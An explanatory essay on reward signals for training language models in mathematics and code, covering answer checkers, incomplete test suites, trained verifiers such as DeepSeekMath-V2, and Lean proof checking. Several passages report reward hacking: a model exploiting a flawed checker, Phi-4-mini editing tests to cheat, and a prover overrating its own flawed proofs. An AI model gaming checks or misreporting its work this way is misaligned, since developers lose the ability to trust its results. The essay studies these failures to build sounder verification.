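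Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the language model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Training with it reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because the model gained too little from exploiting it. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts before training is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable it will be during training.

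### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that judges every answer correctly can still reward bad reasoning. In a third solution to √(x + 6) = x, the writer squares both sides, finds 3 and −2, and discards −2 because answers to school problems are usually positive. The solution ends with 3 and earns the full reward. But the same habit gives the wrong answer to −√(x + 6) = x, which leads to the same quadratic and has −2 as its only solution.

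Guessing makes this worse on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model can work out 20% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. It will guess correctly on another 20%, so half of its rewarded solutions contain no valid reasoning. With ten options, the share falls to 29%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) also considers which wrong options to offer, because a model that avoids some of them for superficial reasons can do better than chance. Its remedy is to design wrong options that a model is likely to choose if its reasoning is wrong.

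It is hard to measure how often sound-looking answers have unsound reasoning behind them. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes an audit of 105 solutions to graduate-level science questions, all of which had passed a check of their steps. A language model rejected the reasoning in 34 solutions, 25 of which had the right final answer. No person confirmed the model's verdicts, and it did not have all the intermediate results, so some of those 25 solutions may have been sound.

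Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, try to reward better reasoning without grading each step. They start from the idea that a good solution to one problem should help a language model solve another. Let r be a solution to problem q, and let e_r be a good reference solution to a different problem e_q. They define the Evidence Gain of r as

Δ(q, r) = average of [ log π(e_r | q, r, e_q) − log π(e_r | e_q) ],

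where π is the probability under the language model in training, and the average is over a set of reference solutions. Δ is high if reading r makes good solutions to other problems more likely.

Calculating Δ for every solution would take too long, so Mei and colleagues' method, In-Context RLVR, instead puts one of the reference solutions in the prompt before the problem during training. By Bayes' rule, if a solution would make the reference more likely, the reference also makes that solution more likely. The model therefore writes solutions with a high Δ more often, and the checker rewards those with correct answers. Mei and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to multiplying the ordinary reward by a number proportional to e^Δ. A correct solution whose Δ is 0.1 higher counts for about 11% more, and a wrong one still gets no reward.

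The method raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 53.9% to 56.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 65.3% to 67.8% with a seven-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came on hard problems. The models had no demonstrations during these tests.

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Another language model scored the reasoning's quality, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 with Δ. The 1,082 reference solutions also came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, so some of the gain may come from imitating it. The method gives less weight to poor solutions with the right answer but still rewards them, so the unsound solution to √(x + 6) = x would earn some reward.

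### Incomplete tests for code

A test suite checks a program on particular inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it fails only on others. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a number c and returns every real solution of √(x + c) = x, and the tests use c = 2, 6 and 12, for which the answers are 2, 3 and 4. A function that always returns the larger root of x² − x − c = 0 passes all three tests. But for c = −3/16 the equation has two solutions, 1/4 and 3/4, and the function returns only 3/4. A function that stored the three expected answers would also pass.

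Real test suites can let incorrect programs pass. In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Rajan had an automated attacker search for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, and a model honestly trying to repair the software could pass with a wrong repair much less often.

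Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but the new tests can be wrong. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80-fold, the measured success rates of language models fell by up to 19% to 29%. On MBPP, a similar set, inspection showed that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. Rajan also had a language model write tests to close the gaps in the audited tasks, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

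Incomplete tests do not always spoil training. In one experiment, MBPP's original tests inflated the reward, but accuracy on separate problems stayed the same, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The model evidently did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. The result is very different when the model can change the tests. In one experiment where it could, the small model Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs worked.

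### Work without a short answer

A program can sometimes check an answer even when many different answers would be right. For example, a single object that meets the conditions of a mathematical conjecture but not its conclusion is enough to refute it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a separate program for each theorem checks the objects that a language model proposes. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the verdicts and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. One of the wrongly accepted objects met the conditions but did not contradict the conclusion. Somebody has to supply a checker for each theorem, just as somebody has to supply reference answers.

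A program can't easily check a written proof. Two sound proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common, so a program can't check one by comparing it with the other. Checking the last line doesn't help either, because it is the statement given in the problem. A developer could ask only for the solution of √(x + 6) = x and check that it is 3, but this wouldn't test whether the model can prove that there are no other solutions. A program can, however, check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

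Explanations are hard to score partly because accuracy isn't enough. An explanation of why squaring added a root can be accurate and still useless to a pupil who doesn't know what a root is. Quizzing the pupil afterwards could give a score, but a language model might learn to give away the quiz answers. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-labelled data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

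A research claim may not have a reference answer yet. If a language model proposes that a certain compound slows a disease, a program can check its arithmetic and rerun its analysis, but finding out whether the compound works may take years of trials. A developer could train the model on claims that researchers have already settled, but the model may have read the results, in which case a high score would show that it remembers which claims held up. A new claim would still need a judge who can assess the evidence.

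## Trained verifiers

When no program can check a piece of work, a developer can train a language model to check it. A trained verifier learns from many labelled solutions to estimate whether a new solution, or a single step in one, is correct. Because correctness is its only criterion, the developer can use all the labels to teach it to find errors, which seems to be the skill that a few demonstrations are least able to teach.

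### A verifier for school problems

OpenAI created GSM8K, the set of school word problems, to train an early verifier of this kind. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) began with 7,500 training problems and solutions written by people. They trained a GPT-3 model on these solutions, then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem, or 750,000 in all. They labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. A second GPT-3 model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest.

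With the full training set, a six-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. With small training sets, adding a verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues believe this is because the verifier memorised the correct answers faster than it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

A verifier trained on only a few problems can memorize the answer to each without using the reasoning in the solutions. If the training data contains 100 solutions to √(x + 6) = x, the rule "a solution is correct if it ends with 3" fits all 100 labels, and it would fit another thousand solutions to the same equation. To learn something more general, the verifier needs many different problems, no matter how many solutions to each it is trained on.

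This is early but limited evidence against teaching correctness with a few examples. Cobbe and colleagues compared the verifier with fine-tuning the model that wrote the solutions, so a verifier trained on little data could have judged solutions better than chance and still not beaten fine-tuning. GPT-3 was also weak at these problems, while current few-shot methods start from models that can solve many of them. The 175-billion-parameter verifier began to help with fewer training problems than the six-billion-parameter one, which suggests that a stronger model needs less data.

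Even with all the data, the verifier may have done little real checking. Small verifiers were still remarkably effective at choosing among a much larger model's solutions, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. A verifier that made a prediction after every token did better than one that made a single prediction at the end. They suggested that the extra predictions lead the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout the solution instead of memorising the answer.

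### Labels for answers and labels for steps

An outcome label is based only on the final answer. Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can generate them, but, like the rewards from an answer checker, they mark some bad reasoning as correct.

Each step label applies to a single step of a solution. In the solution to √(x + 6) = x that rejects −2 because school answers are usually positive, a person would mark the squaring and factorising as correct and that last reason as wrong. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made this approach well known in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label the steps of solutions to problems from MATH, and found that a verifier trained on these labels chose better solutions than one trained on outcome labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 step labels.

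A process reward model is a verifier that judges each step of a solution. The one in *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, outputs "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a yes or no for the whole solution.

Ten step labels can carry up to ten bits of information, compared with one for an outcome label, and they show where the error is. When a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, they also rule out "ends with the right answer" as the rule for judging solutions. But someone who understands the mathematics has to read every line. Expert reading is slow, even when it is only used to build a test. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, 48 people who had at least taken doctoral courses spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

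### Verifiers that write a critique first

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier output a number without writing out any reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes newer verifiers that, like other generative reward models, write a critique before judging each step. The verifier in *GenPRM* (2025) also writes and runs code as part of its check. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 23,000 examples, but with extra compute at test time it outperformed a Qwen verifier with 72 billion parameters.

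*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) claims an even larger reduction in labels. Its verifier needed only 8,000 step labels, about a hundredth of the number in PRM800K. The paper reports that this verifier outperformed others trained on orders of magnitude more labels, which gave scores without reasoning.

Earlier training made the saving in step labels possible. The language model could already follow algebra and write out an argument, and its new training data came from a language model. The 8,000 labels improved a judge that could do some of the judging without them. There were about 60 times as many labels as the 130 demonstrations in the largest few-shot experiments.

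A verifier can also learn to reason from training that scores only its verdicts. Su and colleagues trained their mathematics teacher this way, rewarding it when it named the better of two solutions. Its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 96.4%. It also improved on RM-Bench, so shortcuts in RewardBench are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The same training lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Su and colleagues point out that this kind of reward is the same for a sound critique and a mistaken one if both end in the right verdict.

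### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek has trained a verifier whose critiques also affect its reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this verifier, which grades proofs without a reference solution, along with a "meta-verifier" that checks its criticisms and a prover that writes proofs and learns from the grades.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a language model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. In describing this stage, Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts scored, so it is hard to say how few labels would have been enough.

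If s is the experts' score for a proof and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole. Suppose the verifier gives the long solution to √(x + 6) = x a score of 0 and blames the factorisation. The factorisation is right and the real error is elsewhere, but the score matches the experts', so the verifier earns the full reward.

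To close the loophole, experts also scored some of the verifier's critiques on whether the faults it reported were real and whether those faults justified its score. The team trained the meta-verifier on these scores, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, some of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

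The prover's main reward is the verifier's score for its proof. At first, when the team asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment. Leaving out the format check, the total is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 m (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when m has its highest value, 1.

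| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that has failed to prove something therefore does better by reporting the failure. The best strategy is to find and fix any faults before submitting the proof.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find and experts needed longer to label its proofs. The team automated the labelling by having the verifier assess each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues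 say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

Repeated checking works if the verifier has some chance of finding the error. If it detects an error in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that 64 attempts all miss it is 0.8⁶⁴, which is less than one in a million. But if the verifier can't detect a particular error, the proof receives a label of 1, and the next version of the verifier learns from that label to accept the error.

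For the hardest problems, the prover started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. It refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

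People graded these proofs, whereas some of the paper's other comparisons rely on its own verifier. Every proof they judged fully correct had passed all 64 assessments. Labels can therefore teach a language model to grade proofs well enough to train a strong prover, even without reference solutions. But this took far more than a handful of examples, and the verifier started from a model already trained in mathematical and programming reasoning.

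### Judges that use tools

Letting a judge run programs or search the web can also improve its checking without further training. Findeis and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to choose which tools would help evaluate a response. The system runs those tools on both responses and gives the results to the judge, which then chooses between the responses.

The system did well on RewardMATH, the benchmark whose correct solutions were rewritten in a model's style. For each of its 483 problems, Findeis and colleagues paired the correct solution with one wrong solution, so guessing would score 50%.

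| GPT-4o's instructions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| A short request to pick the better answer | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| Arena-Hard's longer instructions, which include writing its own answer first | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The longer instructions alone raised accuracy by 12.5 points, so with a good prompt the tools added less than five points. The figures with tools come from a single run. On other tests, giving GPT-4o the same kinds of tools without the rest of the system made no notable difference, and on simple programming tasks the full system lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Tools are also less useful for proofs, because a program that tries many numbers may find a counterexample but can't show that an argument covers every case.

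### Agreement with expert graders

Several studies from 2026 measured how closely automatic graders agree with experts on olympiad proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and a mark of 6 or more counted as a pass. The table shows how often judge and expert agreed on pass or fail for 200 of the proofs.

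| Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters here because most of the proofs were bad. The differences among the four models are too small to rank them, so the cheap open models were about as good as the expensive ones. This may be because the judges had a reference solution. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which judges had no reference and the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the best ones.

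Grayzel also tried a stricter rule on all 1,000 proofs, passing a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it. Experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. By Grayzel's figures, 34% of the proofs in the set were good, and the rule passed 78% of the good proofs and about 7% of the bad ones. If only 5% of a prover's proofs were good and the rule's error rates stayed the same, about 37% of the passing proofs would be good.

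Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set a harder test. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models for an exact mark from 0 to 7. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.

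Two experts reached 0.76, while no model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. The test has only 48 solutions, and it uses planted errors instead of a prover's own. But the models' errors were systematic. With one standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.3 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

Part of the problem is how a judge arrives at a mark. Ospanov and colleagues had each model argue for every mark from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments, with more attempts for the most promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. The method requires a reference solution.

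They also trained two Qwen models on proofs with planted errors, which a language model had generated from four competitions. The next table shows agreement on such proofs before and after training.

| Model | With reference and marking scheme | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after | 0.47 | 0.06 |

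Training clearly helped when the models had a reference and a marking scheme, but without them both models stayed close to chance. They seem to have learned to apply a marking scheme without learning to find errors on their own. Ospanov and colleagues ran these models without the usual stage of written reasoning, which may have made errors much harder to find. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, which grades without a reference, writes a long analysis before it gives a score.

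### Training against an imperfect verifier

Agreement on a fixed set of proofs is weak evidence that a verifier will stay reliable once a prover is optimized to score well. When Cobbe and colleagues let their verifier choose among more solutions, accuracy rose until there were about 400 per problem and then fell, probably because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. Training the prover adds to this risk because it makes such solutions more common.

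*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training a language model with a weak verifier and with a strong one, on questions in medicine and science. The standard for both was the majority vote of a panel of reference judges. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92% of the time. During training with GPT-4o-mini, the reward it gave rose sharply, but the reward based on the panel's votes rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards rose together. By the panel's standard, 15% to 28% of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B newly gave during training was still wrong, but that share did not grow, so the language model apparently had not learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

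These questions were not proofs, but the result suggests that a verifier's errors, like an answer checker's, matter less if they are hard to exploit. But a better verifier usually takes more compute to run. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes training a small model to prove theorems, explains that a grader has to be fast as well as close to human judgment, because training can't proceed until the grades arrive. Its developers chose GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and faster grader.

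Other teams have adopted DeepSeekMath-V2 or its reward. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses DeepSeekMath-V2 to score each solution 1 or 0. The paper says this suits olympiad problems better than checking the final answer, but is "more vulnerable to judge artifacts". The training also stores rare successful proofs and reuses them later. If the verifier wrongly accepted one, the prover will learn from the same bad proof several times.

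Developers can watch for this by having a different judge grade some of the prover's work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's model Nemotron on 9,597 proof problems with a reward based on DeepSeekMath-V2's, without the self-assessment part. Both the training reward and the model's score on a separate evaluation judged by GPT-5.5 improved quickly. If the prover had only been exploiting quirks of the training verifier, its evaluation score would probably not have risen too. But a second language model may miss some of the same errors, and both scores would then rise while those errors became more common.

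## Formal proof checking

If a trained verifier can't detect a particular error, running it 64 times won't help. A formal proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. But someone first has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, in which each symbol has one exact meaning. Most recent AI work of this kind uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it.

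### A short proof in Lean

Squaring √(x + 6) = x leads to (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. The solver then has to show that x is 3, using the fact that x can't be negative. With the help of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that step looks like this:

```
theorem only_root (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x)
    (h : (x - 3) * (x + 2) = 0) : x = 3 := by
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h with h1 | h2
  · linarith
  · linarith
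```

The first line names the theorem, introduces a real number x, and adds the assumption hx, that x is at least 0. The second line adds the assumption h, that the product is zero, and gives the conclusion, x = 3, after the colon. The words ":= by" begin the proof. The third line splits the proof into two cases, x − 3 = 0 and x + 2 = 0, using a Mathlib theorem that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The fourth line proves the first case with linarith, a procedure for simple arithmetic with equations and inequalities. The last line uses linarith again to show that x + 2 = 0 contradicts hx, so this case can't arise.

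Without hx, the last line would fail, since nothing would rule out x = −2. A Lean version of the long solution, which gives both roots as answers, would also fail, because it would have to prove that every root of the quadratic solves the original equation, and −2 does not.

Commands such as linarith are programs called tactics. Each one builds part of a proof in Lean's underlying logic, and Lean passes the finished proof to a much smaller program, the kernel. The kernel checks that every step applies a permitted rule, for example that q follows from p together with "p implies q", and that the whole proof establishes the stated theorem. If a bug in linarith produced a bad step, the kernel would reject the proof. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or a language model that wrote the proof. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

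Lean users can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and they can add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. An inconsistent axiom would make it possible to prove anything. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual standard, which is that the code compiles without "sorry" or extra axioms. The kernel could also contain a bug. The Lean FRO lists two projects from 2026 that reduce this risk. Lean Kernel Arena compares independent checkers, and Comparator exports a proof and checks it again in isolation.

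The kernel needs no demonstrations, because its programmers coded both the criterion and the procedure for applying it. It needs no reference answers either, and the same program can check a theorem about triangles or one about prime numbers. Since it learned nothing from examples, it can't have learned to prefer long or tidy proofs. However, a writer has to justify many steps that a human reader would simply accept.

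### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained a system called AlphaProof with this signal. Training requires many formal problems, but most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, so the team had a version of DeepMind's language model Gemini translate about a million problems into Lean. The model produced many versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. In the team's tests, it translated a problem successfully on the first attempt about 60% of the time.

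Mistranslations do little harm at this stage. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement it receives. Either result is valid training data, even if the statement has little to do with the original problem.

AlphaProof finds a proof by searching through possible tactics, much as a chess program searches through moves. Lean shows what remains to be proved, a neural network suggests tactics, and Lean runs them and returns the new goals. In the short proof above, the only goal at the start is x = 3. Splitting it into cases creates two goals, and the search has to prove both. The network also estimates how promising each position is, so the search can concentrate on the better ones.

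When Lean accepts a complete proof, AlphaProof learns from it. The network becomes more likely to suggest the tactics that worked and better at judging which goals it can prove. However, AlphaProof can't learn this way from a problem it never proves. For the hardest problems, it therefore generates many variants, some of them easier, and trains on those before returning to the original.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. DeepMind's geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two systems together had reached the level of a silver medallist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, since a translation error would have meant solving the wrong problem. Contestants have nine hours, while the result took "several days of computation", according to the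 paper as quoted in Science Media Centre's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

Formal proofs have since reached research mathematics. The Lean FRO's milestones for 2026 include proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, which a successor called AlphaProof Nexus found in May. They also include a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September.

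Some newer systems write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, then translate it into Lean. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model found its solution in about 88 hours, and that translating it into formal language and checking it took another 17.

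### True theorems that miss the point

Lean guarantees that a proof fits its formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind.

Suppose a language model translates the problem of finding every solution of √(x + 6) = x, with the long solution's answer, as "if √(x + 6) = x, then x = 3 or x = −2". This is true because the only solution is 3, so Lean would accept a proof. But the statement only rules out other solutions. It doesn't require both 3 and −2 to be solutions, so a wrong answer can pass a perfect proof checker. The statement "√(x + 6) = x if and only if x = 3 or x = −2" includes that requirement, and it is false because −2 is not a solution.

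*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from university mathematics, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. In a faithful translation, the set K is not empty, and there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator reverses the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes "for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivial, because x can be y itself. The one-line proof works for any function, continuous or not.

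In another version, the translator forgets to require that K is not empty. That statement is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. No prover will succeed, so somebody may investigate. The reversed version is more dangerous because it has a valid proof.

### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean were faithful. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean found it well formed, and two language models from different families both judged that it matched the original. The best-equipped system, an agent with access to Lean and other tools, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but faithful translations for only 57.7%. At least one judge therefore rejected about a third of the translations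 that compiled.

The judges can also be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues had stronger models review the translations that compiled but failed the comparison, and validated this review against human labels. For six of the seven simpler systems they tested, between 78% and 100% of these failures were real errors. They also found that feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in producing code that compiles, though nearly half of the improvement consisted of translations that were judged to differ in meaning from the original.

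Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, but 21% of its own one-shot translations. These figures come from a single judge, which is older than the other two models and may have missed some of their subtler errors. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of the translations by a leading system changed the meaning.

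Several methods give the judge a more specific task than deciding whether two statements match. *FormalRx* (2026) has a model name the type of error from a list, point to the faulty code and write a correction. The list includes missing premises, altered quantifiers ("every" and "some") and truncation errors. Truncation errors occur because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores a translated proof step on several aspects. A high average can't make up for a low score on a critical aspect, so a translation that proves the converse of the original fails even if the rest is right.

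A theorem statement can look right but depend on a faulty definition in another file. *MechAlign* (2026) traces the definitions a statement depends on and gives them to a reviewing model along with the statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a model match each part of the original text with part of the formal version and mark where it needs more context to decide.

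### Who judges the translation

These methods bring back part of the problem that the kernel solved, because deciding whether a formal statement matches what its author meant takes judgment, and no program encodes the criterion. Researchers can give a judge examples of good and bad translations, but it may learn a shortcut, as reward models do. Translations with planted errors have the same weakness as proofs with planted errors, since real mistakes may look different. A judge may also misinterpret a problem in the same way as the translator, especially if both come from the same family of models.

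The problem is much smaller than before, though, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. Each result came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), so a reader could check the formal statements and leave the proofs to Lean. A mathematician who could spend months on the proofs might get through the statements in a day. De Moura argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, partly because a reader can click through to each definition. But short statements still need careful reading, because the faithful version of the theorem about maxima and the trivial one contain nearly the same symbols.

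Shared definitions reduce the work further. If a statement uses Mathlib's definition of a continuous function, the reader can rely on a definition that many people have already used and examined. Formal Conjectures, a project DeepMind set up in 2025, does something similar for whole problems by collecting formal statements of open conjectures. People can examine these statements before anyone has a proof to defend. Shared libraries help least with new theories, whose objects they may not yet include.

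People can't review 80 million training statements, but a mistranslation among them mostly just gives AlphaProof some irrelevant practice. Accuracy matters much more when somebody claims to have solved a particular problem, and then there are few enough statements for people to read. It is risky to reward a system for proving its own translation of a problem, because it could learn to choose translations that are easy to prove, like the one with the reversed order.

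### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

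Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

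A proof in Lean would have exposed the sign error if the argument depended on it. Lean also makes it harder for an error in one paper to spread to others, because a theorem that relies on another result has to include a proof of that result or state it as an assumption. This matters here because, as Leech and colleagues note, one of the collection's most important claims relies on two other new and unconfirmed results. The claim is that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

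For results with a Lean proof, the main remaining question is whether the formal statements match the original problems. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that they do four days after the release. They were less worried about a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly primes are spaced. The written proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a misleading translation. Someone outside OpenAI had also repeated the Lean check.

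By late November, there was still no general verdict on the collection. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

In an independent study, Bastounis and colleagues found a different gap in OpenAI's earlier Navier-Stokes work: the written paper and the Lean code don't contain the same proof. The paper claims to control a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong,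 only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

They also show how this can happen in a much simpler case. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its version, and Lean accepted the theorem even though the original proof was wrong.

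A developer who rewards a language model only for proofs that Lean accepts is not rewarding it for a correct written explanation. Mathematicians often want that explanation more than confirmation that the proof is correct. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as close to an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

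### Programs and work without a formal statement

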